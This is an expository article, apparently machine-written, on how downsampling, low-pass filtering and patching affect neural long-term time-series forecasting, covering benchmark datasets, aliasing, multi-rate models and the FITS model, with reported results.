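# Downsampling, Patching and Low-Pass Filtering in Time-Series Forecasting

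## Forecasting far ahead, and what frequency means in a time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a customer's hourly electricity use or the air temperature at a weather station every ten minutes. A forecasting model takes a stretch of these measurements and predicts the ones that follow. Long-term forecasting means predicting tens or hundreds of steps ahead, and since about 2020 it has had its own research literature, most of it about neural networks. Several successful models begin by discarding or regrouping part of their input. Some keep only one value in every few (downsampling), some remove fast fluctuations and keep slow ones (low-pass filtering), and others group neighbouring values into short runs and treat each run as a single unit (patching). A common explanation for their success is that fast variation is the least useful part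 of a series for long-term forecasting. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of the task and its data, and a precise definition of "fast".

### The task and the benchmark data

The model receives the last L values of a series, called the look-back window, and predicts the next T values, called the forecast horizon. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current networks produce all T values in one pass. The older method is to predict one value, feed it back in as input, and repeat, which lets early mistakes accumulate.

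The forecast horizon T is by convention 96, 192, 336 or 720 time steps, so T = 720 covers thirty days of hourly data but only five days of ten-minute data. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) traces this convention to *Informer* (2020), which introduced a forecasting model of the same name. The model is a Transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, which compares every input unit ("token") with every other.

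Most of the experiments in this field use the same few public datasets:

| Dataset | Channels | Sampling interval | Time steps | Steps per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 24 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 96 |
| Weather | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | 144 |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 24 |
| Traffic | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 24 |
| Exchange | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 | 1 |

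A channel is one variable of a dataset. The ETT sets record the oil temperature and six load measurements of each of two electrical transformers in China from July 2016 to July 2018. Weather holds readings from one station in Jena, Germany, in 2020. Electricity holds the electricity consumption of 321 clients, Traffic the share of time that vehicles occupy sensors on San Francisco freeways, and Exchange the daily exchange rates of eight countries. The ETTm interval is 15 minutes, although several papers print "5min". ETTm has 69,680 time steps, exactly four times the 17,420 in the hourly ETTh sets, which cover the same two years.

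These are modest datasets with known faults. *Ellipsoidal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports some 10,000 entries in ETTh2 stuck at 88.29 for months on end. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) calls Weather and Exchange too small and idiosyncratic to be reliable benchmarks. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard sets are dominated by strong, stable cycles that simple statistical methods already capture. This is hard to dispute for electricity and road traffic. If it is true of the standard sets in general, results on them mainly show how well a method forecasts periodic data.

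### Scoring, normalisation and channels

The usual score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between forecast $\hat y$ and outcome $y$:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2$$

Researchers average the squared error over all channels and all windows in a test period that comes after the training period. They first standardise each channel by subtracting its training-split mean and dividing by its training-split standard deviation, as *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) describes. On this scale, a forecaster that always predicted the training mean would score about 1 if the test period varied as much as the training period did.

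Many models then normalise a second time, window by window. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, proposed the standard version in 2022. With $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ the mean and standard deviation of the look-back window $x$ itself, and $f$ the model, the core of it is

$$\tilde x=\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x},\qquad \hat y=\sigma_x f(\tilde x)+\mu_x$$

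The model thus learns shapes, and the window supplies level and scale. This helps when levels drift between training and test, but it can hurt when they do not. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) trained one architecture with and without the normalization and tested on new dates and new customers or sensors. On Electricity, with L = 168 and T = 24, normalization reduced the error from 23.55 to 0.93 (not on the standardised scale used elsewhere). On Traffic, it increased the error from 6.51 to 7.30. Traffic's levels differ little between periods and between sensors, so removing the window's mean and scale discarded useful information.

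The other standard choice is how to treat the channels. A channel-dependent model uses the past of all channels to forecast each one. A channel-independent model forecasts each channel from its own past only, with one set of weights for all of them, so on Traffic, which has 862 sensors, every stretch of time yields 862 training examples instead of one. In *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*, Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) trained seven kinds of model both ways on nine datasets, and channel independence lowered error by at least 20% on average for almost every kind. The data may partly explain this, since *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) finds very limited dependence among the channels of ETT, Electricity, Weather and Traffic. Channel independence also simplifies the discussion of frequency that follows, which can treat one series at a time.

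### Frequency in a 480-hour window

Any window of L values is a sum of waves, each completing a whole number of cycles across the window. The discrete Fourier transform finds how much of each wave the window contains:

$$X_k=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}x_t\,e^{-2\pi i k t/L}$$

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine that complete exactly k cycles in L steps, and the sum measures how well the window matches them. The result $X_k$ is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the amplitude of the wave, and its angle gives the phase, which is where in its cycle the wave starts. For real-valued data, the frequency index k only needs to run from 0 to L/2. $X_0$ is the sum of the values in the window, so subtracting the window's mean from each value makes $X_0$ zero. If no component is deleted, an inverse transform rebuilds the original values exactly.

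*FITS* (Xu, Zeng and Xu, 2023) illustrates this with 480 hours of oil temperature from ETTh1. Since 480 hours are 20 days, a daily cycle repeats 20 times in the window and sits at index 20. A single sine wave can't reproduce real daily patterns, which have flatter nights, steeper mornings and sometimes two peaks. Building such a shape takes additional waves, called harmonics, that also repeat every 24 hours: a 12-hour wave at index 40, an 8-hour wave at index 60, and so on up to index 240, where a cycle lasts two hours. A pattern that repeated identically every day, whatever its shape, would occupy only index 0 and the twelve multiples of 20, leaving the other 228 indices empty.

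Random noise, by contrast, spreads its power evenly, on average, over all the indices if each hour's disturbance is independent of the last. This difference makes filtering attractive, because deleting a component that is mostly noise removes little useful signal. But a low-pass filter can also remove fast components that are predictable. The 3-hour harmonic at index 160, for example, is as predictable as the daily cycle itself if it belongs to the daily pattern.

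A cycle's index depends on the window length. In 336 hours the daily cycle moves to index 14 and the weekly cycle falls exactly on index 2. In 480 hours the week fits 2.86 times, so its power spreads over neighbouring indices. "High frequency" is also relative, because it means fast compared with the sampling interval. A 480-step window of ETTm1 covers five days and puts the daily cycle at index 5 of 240, among the slow components, although the physical cycle is the same. The fastest wave that any sampling can represent takes two steps per cycle. Faster variation appears as a slower pattern, an effect known as aliasing.

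A pure wave is easy to forecast once its amplitude and phase are known, because moving ahead in time doesn't change the amplitude and shifts the phase by an angle proportional to the frequency. For the same reason, a timing error affects fast waves more than slow ones. If events run one hour late, the daily wave is off by 15 degrees and the two-hour wave by 180 degrees, which puts its peaks where its troughs should be.

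### What a restriction costs and what it saves

Every model has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others that does not come from the training data. Deleting fast components is a strong one. Its effect on error follows from a standard decomposition of the expected squared error, taken over the different training sets that one might have drawn:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]=\text{noise}+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

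The noise term is the part of the outcome that no model could predict from the window. Bias is the error that remains however much data the model learns from, because the true pattern lies outside what it can express. Variance is the error from fitting accidents of the particular training set. (Statistical bias and inductive bias are different notions, but a preference that does not match the data produces the statistical kind.)

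A linear map from L = 336 hours to T = 96, the simplest forecaster, has 32,256 weights, one for each pair of input and output steps. The twelve months of training data in ETTh1 contain about 26 non-overlapping 336-hour windows per channel, so many of those weights will partly reflect chance. Keeping every fourth input value cuts the weights to 8,064 and lowers variance, but it raises bias if the future depends on the skipped values in a way that the kept values do not capture. Which effect is larger depends on the series and on the amount of training data, because more data reduces variance but not bias.

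Restrictions do exclude real patterns. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that linear models generally struggle with aperiodic signals and with channels whose periods differ. Han and colleagues similarly describe channel independence as trading capacity for robustness. Their explanation differs slightly from the textbook one because they stress that each channel's statistics drift between the training and test periods, and that an average over channels drifts less.

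### Detail in the input and detail in the forecast

A model can lose detail in its input or in its output, and discussions of "removing high frequencies" often confuse the two. Downsampling the look-back window removes detail only from the input. In *A Time Series Is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), for example, a model received every fourth hour of a 380-hour Traffic window but still forecast all 96 hourly values of the horizon. Such a model can forecast a sharp rush-hour peak because it learned the shape from the training targets. FITS, a small linear model that works on Fourier components, removes detail from both the input and the output. It deletes the window's components above a cutoff and builds its forecast from a spectrum that is zero above the same physical frequency, so training cannot make it predict faster oscillations. Patching need not remove detail from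 either, since every value in a patch enters the model and the output can still consist of T separate values.

The difference matters because the squared error over the horizon is the sum of the errors at each frequency. Leaving a wave out of the forecast adds that wave's full power to the error. Including it at the right size but with random timing adds twice that power on average. A smooth forecast is therefore best under MSE when fast variation is unpredictable, but it adds avoidable error when the fast variation is a harmonic of a stable daily cycle. Removing detail from the input alone raises the error only by as much as the deleted values would have improved the forecast.

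### The linear models of 2022

Researchers began to question input design after an embarrassing result for Transformers. Between 2020 and 2022, papers introducing Informer, Autoformer, FEDformer and other Transformers had each reported lower errors on these benchmarks. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared these models with a single linear layer, applied to each channel with shared weights, and with two variants. NLinear subtracts the last value of the window, applies the layer and adds the value back, which is a simple form of instance normalisation. DLinear uses a moving average over 25 steps to separate a slow trend from the remainder, applies one linear layer to each, and sums the results. The moving average is a crude low-pass filter, but DLinear discards nothing because it keeps both parts.

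With T = 96, DLinear reached an MSE of 0.140 on Electricity, against 0.193 for FEDformer, the best Transformer. On Traffic, their MSEs were 0.410 and 0.587. On Exchange, repeating the last observed value beat every Transformer.

The comparison was uneven because the linear models had L = 336 and the Transformers L = 96. Zeng and colleagues also report the plain linear layer with L = 96. It still wins easily on Exchange, but on ETTh1 it loses narrowly to FEDformer at all four horizons (0.400 against 0.376 at T = 96). They defended the comparison by showing that longer windows did not help the Transformers, whose errors stayed flat or grew as L increased, whereas the linear models improved markedly. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but it leaves open why these Transformers could not use a longer history.

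Another experiment hints that the Transformers made little use of the history they were given. Zeng and colleagues had them forecast the same 720 steps twice, once from the 96 steps immediately before and once from the 96 steps before those. With the older input, FEDformer's error on Electricity rose only from 0.251 to 0.265, and Autoformer's error on Traffic did not rise. Zeng and colleagues concluded that forecasting this far ahead depends on trend and periodicity, and that recent detail is of little use. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but it would look the same if recent detail were useful and these models had failed to use it.

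Nie and colleagues responded the same year with PatchTST, a channel-independent Transformer that takes patches as its tokens and put Transformers back ahead of DLinear on most benchmarks. A year later, Xu and colleagues introduced FITS, a simpler model with about 10,000 parameters. Simple and elaborate models have remained close in accuracy since. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, reduced PatchTST to one narrow layer and roughly matched its published accuracy, which suggests that a small network is enough for these benchmarks. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, trained about 5,000 networks on 14 datasets and found that slight changes to the experimental set-up could overturn claims of progress.

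Look-back length still affects results a good deal, even for pretrained forecasters, which learn from many datasets and then predict new series without retraining. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) reran four of them with the history cut to 512 steps. Error rose by 15.3% for two models and by 6.2% for a third, with no clear effect on the fourth. These increases are as large as many of the gains that papers credit to a new way of preparing the input, so a comparison that thins the input and lengthens the window at the same time cannot show which change helped.

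## Downsampling the input series

The simplest way to downsample a look-back window is to keep only every d-th value. With d = 4, a window of 480 hourly values becomes 120 values spaced four hours apart. Another method replaces each block of d consecutive values with its average. Interpolation draws a curve through the original values and samples it at fewer, evenly spaced points. These methods treat fast variation very differently, and some remove none of it.

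### The Nyquist limit and aliasing

The highest frequency a series can contain is half its sampling rate, called the Nyquist limit, because the fastest wave takes two steps per cycle. This limit applies to the benchmark data before any model processes them. *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that the daily Exchange series contains no high-frequency content for a filter to work on. The Electricity series has already lost some of its high-frequency content because its meters recorded consumption every 15 minutes and researchers aggregate the readings to hours, as Challu, Olivares and colleagues (2022) describe in *N-HiTS*.

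Keeping every d-th value lowers the highest frequency the series can represent by a factor of d. For hourly data and d = 4, the shortest visible period rises from two hours to eight. Waves with shorter periods then appear as slower ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, a 6-hour cosine wave has the values 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 1 at hours 0, 4, 8 and 12. A 12-hour cosine wave has the same values at those hours, so the two cannot be distinguished from the kept values alone, and the 6-hour cycle appears as a false 12-hour one. Tian, Jin and colleagues (2026) state in *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* that avoiding aliasing requires the original series to contain no frequencies above $f_s/2d$, where $f_s$ is its sampling rate.

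The Fourier components of the window show the same thing. If $X_k$ are the components of the original L values, the thinned series has the components

$$Y_k=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=0}^{d-1}X_{k+rL/d}$$

so every remaining index collects d of the original ones. (*FVAR* (2025), a paper on image generation, writes out the case d = 2, in which the upper half of the spectrum folds onto the lower half.) In the 480-hour window, the thinned series has indices from 0 to 60, and its index 40 collects $X_{40}$, $X_{160}$, $X_{280}$ and $X_{400}$. For real-valued data the indices above 240 mirror those below, so 280 stands for 200 and 400 for 80. The 12-hour, 3-hour, 2.4-hour and 6-hour cycles therefore all end up in a single number.

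This is less harmful than it sounds if the daily pattern is stable, because all four of those cycles repeat every 24 hours. The thinned series does too, since it contains the same six hours of each day. But if the window starts one hour later, the model receives six different hours. The real 12-hour wave then shifts by 30 degrees and the false one by 60 degrees in the opposite direction, so a model that treats the mixture as one 12-hour wave will get the shape of the day wrong for some starting hours.

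### What averaging and interpolation change

Averaging weakens fast waves before they can fold. The average of d consecutive values multiplies the amplitude of a wave with frequency f, in cycles per time step, by

$$H(f)=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f d)}{d\,\sin(\pi f)}\right|$$

With d = 4, the 24-hour cycle keeps 96% of its amplitude and the 6-hour cycle keeps 43%. The remaining 6-hour signal appears as a false 12-hour cycle. A 4-hour cycle vanishes because each block covers one full cycle. *MSMixer* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model that averages its input at several factors, describes the operation as a low-pass filter with its cutoff at the new Nyquist limit. This description is only roughly right, because an 8-hour wave, which lies exactly at the cutoff, keeps 65% of its amplitude.

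Interpolation can mean two different operations. Linear interpolation places each new point on the straight line between two neighbouring old ones, using no other values, so it behaves much like skipping. Fourier interpolation transforms the window, deletes every frequency component above the new limit and transforms the rest back to the shorter length. As *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) notes, this amounts to an ideal low-pass filter, and no aliasing remains. However, the Fourier transform treats the window as if its end joined its beginning, so a trend creates an artificial jump there. Deleting the high frequencies then produces ripples around the jump, including in the most recent values.

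| Method (hourly data, d = 4) | 24-hour cycle keeps | 12-hour cycle keeps | 6-hour cycle returns as a false 12-hour one at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every fourth value | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear interpolation, new points midway between old ones | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Average blocks of four | 96% | 84% | 43% |
| Fourier interpolation | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The methods also affect noise differently. If the noise in each hourly value is independent, averaging four values cuts the noise variance to a quarter. Keeping every fourth value leaves the variance unchanged because it doesn't alter the values it keeps, so any resulting drop in forecast error cannot come from less noise in the input.

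Engineers normally apply a low-pass filter before they discard values. *How does downsampling affect needle electromyography signals?* (2026), a study of electrical recordings from muscles, calls this standard practice but adds that filtering smooths away the sharp peaks that some downsampling methods are meant to preserve. Forecasting researchers often leave the filter out. The forecasting framework in *MSAR* (2026), for example, keeps every d-th value "without interpolation or filtering".

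### A longer past or a finer one

In 2022, Nie and colleagues traded detail for a longer history on the Traffic dataset. They used a channel-independent Transformer with one value per token to forecast the next 96 hours. With the latest 96 hours as input, the MSE was 0.518. They then kept the input at 96 tokens but drew them from a 380-hour window, taking every fourth value and adding the last one, and the MSE fell to 0.447. Using every value in a 336-hour window lowered it further, to 0.397.

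The second run used the same number of tokens as the first but covered four times as much history. The original 96 hours are only four days, so a model that has to forecast a weekend from Monday-to-Thursday data has no earlier weekend to go by, whereas 380 hours contain two full weeks. The third run covered a slightly shorter span than the second but included every hour, and its error was 11% lower. Downsampling therefore helped by fitting a longer history into the same number of tokens, but the discarded values were still useful. Keeping them required more computation, because a Transformer makes about twelve times as many comparisons with 336 tokens as with 96. Some pretrained forecasters downsample for a similar reason, to limit memory use and training time. The one in *Reverso* (2026) keeps every d-th value when a long cycle would not otherwise fit into its fixed-length input.

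The Traffic experiment covers one dataset and one horizon, and it does not separate the effect of missing detail from that of aliasing, because the window was thinned without filtering. It also varies the span slightly, whereas *MSAR* keeps it fixed. On ETTh1, with L = 576 and T = 336, *MSAR* compares models trained on all 576 values with the same models trained on every sixth value. Thinning raised the MSE of PatchTST from 0.480 to 0.504 and that of DLinear from 0.445 to 0.465.

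The result is the opposite when the same forecasts are scored only at every sixth step. Downsampling then lowered PatchTST's MSE from 0.477 to 0.445 and DLinear's from 0.449 to 0.438. This is probably because every sixth value of an hourly series falls on the same four hours of the day, and so do the scored steps. The downsampled input therefore contained values from the scored hours and none from the other twenty. The published averages imply that PatchTST's MSE at the remaining steps rose from about 0.481 to 0.516. A model with a sixth of the input had less to overfit and did better where its input was relevant, an example of the bias-variance tradeoff.

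*MSAR* attributes the pattern to a mismatch between a coarse input and a fine output. In support of this explanation, training the models to predict only every sixth step further lowered the error at those steps, to 0.433 for PatchTST and 0.425 for DLinear. But DLinear has separate weights for each output step, so removing the other outputs should hardly affect the ones that remain. With the full input, the same change raised DLinear's error from 0.449 to 0.457. Differences of about 0.01 in this experiment may result only from how training went, so DLinear's improvement at the coarse steps is doubtful. PatchTST's improvement of 0.032 is less likely to have that cause.

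### Pooling at several rates

Multi-rate models process the input window at several sampling rates, from fine to coarse, and combine the results. They create the coarser versions by pooling, which replaces each block of values with a single number that summarises it.

N-HiTS, the model of Challu and colleagues, consists of a sequence of blocks, each a small fully connected network. A block first pools its input by taking the largest value in each run of d values. The network computes a small number of coefficients from the shortened input, and the block interpolates them to produce a forecast of T values and a reconstruction of its input. The next block receives the input minus that reconstruction, pools it less heavily and adds finer variation to the forecast. The final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts.

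This design restricts both ends of the model: pooling limits the detail in the input, and interpolation from a few coefficients limits the detail in the output. Challu and colleagues tested the two separately. These are their MSEs, averaged over five datasets and eight runs:

| Version of the model | T = 96 | T = 192 | T = 336 | T = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restriction | 0.196 | 0.263 | 0.346 | 0.548 |
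| Pooled input only | 0.192 | 0.251 | 0.342 | 0.518 |
| Interpolated output only | 0.196 | 0.261 | 0.315 | 0.498 |
| Both | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.315 | 0.484 |

At 96 steps, neither pooling nor interpolation made much difference. At 720 steps, pooling alone lowered the error by 5% and interpolation alone by 9%. When interpolation was already in use, adding pooling made no difference at 336 steps and lowered the error by just under 3% at 720. Much of the benefit at long horizons thus came from a smoother forecast, though from the complete model's results alone, one could easily have credited it to the downsampled input.

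Choosing the largest value is odd from a signal-processing point of view. In a small example from Zou et al., who work on image recognition, taking the larger value of each pair turns the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the sequence is shifted by one step, so that it begins 0, 1, 1, 0, every pair yields 1, so the oscillation disappears and the average level doubles. Averaging the pairs would also lose the oscillation after the shift, because its period is at the new Nyquist limit, but the level would stay at 0.5. Even so, Challu and colleagues found that the maximum gave better forecasts than the average. Perhaps peak height was more useful to the model than a faithful spectrum. Either way, the result is a reason not to rank downsampling methods by their spectra alone.

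TimeMixer (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) downsamples by averaging. For long-term forecasts, it halves the input window three times, so a window of 96 values also yields series of 48, 24 and 12. At each scale, it separates a slow trend from the seasonal remainder. It then passes seasonal information from fine scales to coarse ones and trend information from coarse to fine. A separate predictor at each scale forecasts the full horizon, and the model adds up these forecasts.

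Wang and colleagues removed parts of TimeMixer one at a time. On ETTm1 with T = 336, the complete model had an MSE of 0.390. The MSE rose to 0.402 without the separate predictors and to 0.405 without any exchange between scales. Reversing both directions of exchange gave 0.412, worse than no exchange at all. Adding more coarse versions of the series helped more at long horizons than at short ones, which fits the idea that slow variation matters more for the distant future. These results show the value of adding coarse views, but they provide little evidence about discarding the fine one, because the model always kept the full-resolution window.

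TimeMixer's lead over PatchTST also depends on the look-back length. With L = 96, Wang and colleagues report average MSEs of 0.182 for TimeMixer and 0.216 for PatchTST on Electricity, and 0.484 and 0.529 on Traffic. When Tian and colleagues ran both models with L = 320, the two tied at 0.173 on Electricity and PatchTST led on Traffic, 0.428 to 0.444, although TimeMixer still led on all the ETT sets. A multi-rate view helps less on Electricity and Traffic once the window covers more than a week.

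*MSAR* applies downsampling to the forecast as well as the input. It first predicts widely spaced future values from an equally coarse input, then passes them to a second model that fills in steps between them, and repeats this until the forecast reaches full resolution. Each stage can use an existing forecaster. On Electricity with L = 336, the effect on the average error of each of five forecasters ranged from a 4% reduction to a 2% increase.

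### Models designed to prevent aliasing

Several recent papers treat aliasing as a defect of multi-rate models and try to repair it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPWMixer*, object that average pooling suppresses fast waves too weakly, so some of them fold into the supposed trend. This is correct, as the surviving 43% of the 6-hour cycle shows. Their replacement is the Haar wavelet transform, which turns each pair of neighbouring values a and b into a scaled sum and a scaled difference:

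$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

Together the two numbers determine a and b exactly, so the transform loses no information. But the sum is the pair's average multiplied by √2, so it contains the same folded frequencies as average pooling. The differences could be used to undo the folding, but Li and colleagues' published training procedure passes only the sums and the original window to the forecasting layers. Any advantage their model has therefore does not come from avoiding aliasing in the coarse series.

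A conventional remedy is to filter before sampling. *ROMAN* (2026) does this in a multi-rate system for classifying time series. *Anti-Aliasing Matters* (ICML 2026) does it for forecasting with DMANet, a network that filters before each downsampling step and interpolates afterwards. The paper describes the resulting accuracy as "competitive with common baselines", which is a modest claim if aliasing is a serious problem.

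Tian and colleagues avoid aliasing without deleting fast components. Their method, TimeFT, transforms the window to the frequency domain and splits its spectrum into bands narrow enough for the new sampling rate. It then shifts each band down to start at zero frequency and transforms it back into a series. These series vary slowly enough that keeping only every d-th value causes no aliasing. TimeFT downsamples them from each of the d possible starting positions and passes all the results to the forecasting model, which therefore receives nearly all the original information in a different arrangement.

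With L = 320 and T = 96, adding TimeFT improved two existing models, PhaseFormer and PatchTST. Each PhaseFormer token consists of every d-th value and so suffers from aliasing, although the tokens together contain the whole window. PhaseFormer's error fell on all seven datasets, by between 1.4% on Electricity and 7.5% on ETTm2. PatchTST improved by between 2.0% on Traffic and 10.5% on ETTm2. These gains count against the view that fast components are worthless, since TimeFT preserves them. But they do not show that the models used the fast bands, because separating the bands may have helped only by presenting the slow ones more cleanly.

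In a further test, Tian and colleagues disabled one step of TimeFT at a time. When they left the fast bands unshifted, sampling folded them onto slow frequencies, and the error rose by between 5% on Electricity and 20% on ETTm2. This is the most direct evidence that aliasing harms forecasts. The error rose more, by 20% on Traffic and 41% on ETTm2, when they skipped the sampling step and used whole bands as tokens, even though aliasing cannot occur without sampling. The arrangement of values into tokens evidently mattered more than aliasing. The best d also depended on the window. On ETTm1, small values worked best with L = 96 and larger ones with L = 720.

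### Temporal aggregation in statistics

Statisticians have studied the same choice since the 1970s under the name temporal aggregation. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) traces the subject to a 1972 paper by Amemiya and Wu and distinguishes two forms. Flow aggregation sums the values in each period, as with monthly sales, and equals block averaging up to a constant factor. Stock aggregation keeps the last value in each period, as with a closing price, which amounts to keeping every d-th value.

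Much of this work concerns ARMA models, in which each value depends on previous values (the autoregressive, or AR, part) and on previous random shocks (the moving-average, or MA, part). Aggregation weakens the AR part. If an hourly series carries over 0.9 of each deviation from its mean to the next hour, its four-hour totals carry over 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and its daily totals only 0.08. The MA part grows. Coarser data are smoother, but a larger share of their remaining variation is hard to predict from past values.

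A forecaster who knew the true model exactly could never do worse with fine data than with coarse data, because the fine values determine the totals. Aggregation can therefore help only when the model is wrong or its parameters are uncertain. *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes* (2012) derives approximate forecast errors for when the parameters must be estimated from a limited sample. For wrong models, *To aggregate or not to aggregate* (2021) reviews studies of simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts with a weighted average of past values and gives older ones geometrically smaller weights. When applied to a series with one autoregressive and one moving-average term, this method does worse on aggregated data if the original series has high positive autocorrelation, meaning that neighbouring values are much alike. Otherwise, the benefit of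 aggregation depends on the two terms, the block length and how fast the weights decline. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* adds that forecasting the fine series and summing the results can beat forecasting the totals directly if the moving-average part is large, but otherwise gains little.

Most of these results concern forecasts of totals, often only one period ahead, so they do not carry over directly to a model that must predict 720 separate hours. But the role of autocorrelation explains why the horizon matters. In a random walk, each day's value is the previous value plus an independent shock with variance σ². Exchange rates behave roughly like this. The best forecast for any future day is the latest value, and its expected squared error h days ahead is hσ². If only the average of the last four days is available and is used as the forecast, the expected squared error is hσ² + 0.875σ². Averaging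 therefore nearly doubles the error one day ahead but adds less than 1% at 96 days.

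## Low-pass filtering and the FITS model

Skipping and averaging reduce the number of time steps in the window and affect its high-frequency components only as a side effect. A low-pass filter reduces those components directly, without changing the sampling interval. FITS, a small linear model by Xu and colleagues, is built around such a filter. It has a single trainable layer, and Xu and colleagues tuned only the cutoff and the window length, so changes in its error are easier to trace to the filter than they would be in a Transformer.

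### From the window to the forecast

With a window of 720 hourly values and a horizon of 96 hours, FITS produces a forecast in six steps:

1. It subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation.
2. A Fourier transform turns the 720 values into 361 complex coefficients, with indices from 0 to 360.
3. The filter keeps the first k coefficients and discards the rest.
4. A linear layer multiplies the k coefficients by a matrix of complex weights and adds a complex constant to each result. This gives a slightly larger set of k′ coefficients.
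5. FITS appends zeros until it has 409 coefficients, the number that describes a series of 816 values.
6. An inverse transform turns these into 816 values, and FITS restores the original mean and scale. The first 720 values reconstruct the window, and the last 96 are the forecast.

Training minimizes the squared error between these values and the actual series, either over the forecast alone or over all 816 values. The choice usually makes little difference.

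The weights are complex because a complex number can both resize a wave and move it. If a coefficient has amplitude $|X|$ and phase $\theta$, and the weight is $w=r\,e^{i\varphi}$, then

$$wX=r\,|X|\,e^{i(\theta+\varphi)}$$

The weight multiplies the amplitude by r and advances the phase by φ. For a daily wave, a φ of 90 degrees is a six-hour shift. A real weight could rescale the wave or turn it upside down, but could not shift it by six hours.

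The number of output coefficients follows from the ratio of the two lengths. A wave that completes k cycles in L steps completes

$$k\,\frac{L+T}{L}=k\left(1+\frac{T}{L}\right)$$

cycles in L + T steps. The daily cycle thus moves from index 30 in the 720-hour window to index 34 in the 816-hour output. If that cycle continues unchanged, the layer needs only a weight of 1 from input 30 to output 34. Most waves do not land so neatly. Input 31 corresponds to output 35.13, which lies between two indices, so FITS uses a full matrix that lets every output coefficient draw on every input coefficient. Xu and colleagues call this interpolation because a longer series has more closely spaced frequencies.

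Eefsen, Larsen and colleagues (2024) checked this account on artificial data in *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series*, a replication and critique of FITS. They trained the model on mixtures of sine waves with a base period of 60 steps. The largest weights linked each harmonic in the input to the same harmonic in the output, as expected from the arithmetic.

### The cutoff and the parameter count

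Xu and colleagues place the cutoff at a harmonic of the dominant cycle, so that the filter keeps the components that give the cycle its shape. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, extracted the exact rule from the official code. If the dominant cycle lasts p steps and h is the chosen harmonic, the number of coefficients kept is

$$k=\left(\left\lfloor\frac{L}{p}\right\rfloor+1\right)h+10$$

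where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For L = 720, p = 24 and the second harmonic, k = 31 × 2 + 10 = 72. The output has 72 × 816/720 = 81.6 coefficients, rounded down to 81. The layer therefore has 72 × 81 weights and 81 constants, or 5,913 complex parameters.

The highest index entering the layer is 71, a cycle of 10.1 hours, and the highest leaving it is 80 over a span of 816 hours, a cycle of 10.2 hours. This version of FITS therefore neither receives nor produces cycles shorter than about 10 hours. The filter keeps the 12-hour harmonic of the daily cycle but removes the 8-hour harmonic, at input index 90.

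Each complex parameter consists of two real numbers, so the model stores 11,826 real values. Publications differ on whether they count complex parameters or real values. Ait Yahia and colleagues found a published count of 840 complex parameters for FITS with L = T = 96, where the code gives 1,680 because it counts real values.

The parameter count grows with the square of k, so the saving depends heavily on keeping the cutoff low. At the sixth harmonic, k is 196 and FITS has 43,734 complex parameters, or 87,468 real ones. A plain linear layer from 720 inputs to 96 outputs has 69,216. FITS can exceed the plain layer because it also produces coefficients for the 720 reconstructed hours. With T = 720, the same cutoff saves a lot, since FITS has 154,448 real parameters and the plain layer has 519,120.

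A model with fewer parameters is not always faster. For L = 96 and T = 720 on Electricity, Xu and colleagues report 4,500 to 10,000 parameters for FITS and 139,700 for DLinear, yet FITS took 0.6 milliseconds per forecast and DLinear took 0.4. On a CPU, FITS was slightly faster, at 2.55 milliseconds compared with 3.05 for DLinear.

### The 2023 results

Xu and colleagues compared FITS with PatchTST, DLinear and two other models on seven datasets at four horizons. FITS had the lowest MSE in 20 of the 28 cases and tied for the lowest in one. It lost to PatchTST at the three shorter horizons on both ETTm1 and Traffic. These are the errors on the three larger datasets at the shortest and longest horizons:

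| Dataset and horizon | FITS | PatchTST | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, T = 96 | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.174 |
| Weather, T = 720 | 0.307 | 0.321 | 0.332 |
| Electricity, T = 96 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.140 |
| Electricity, T = 720 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.204 |
| Traffic, T = 96 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.413 |
| Traffic, T = 720 | 0.448 | 0.457 | 0.466 |

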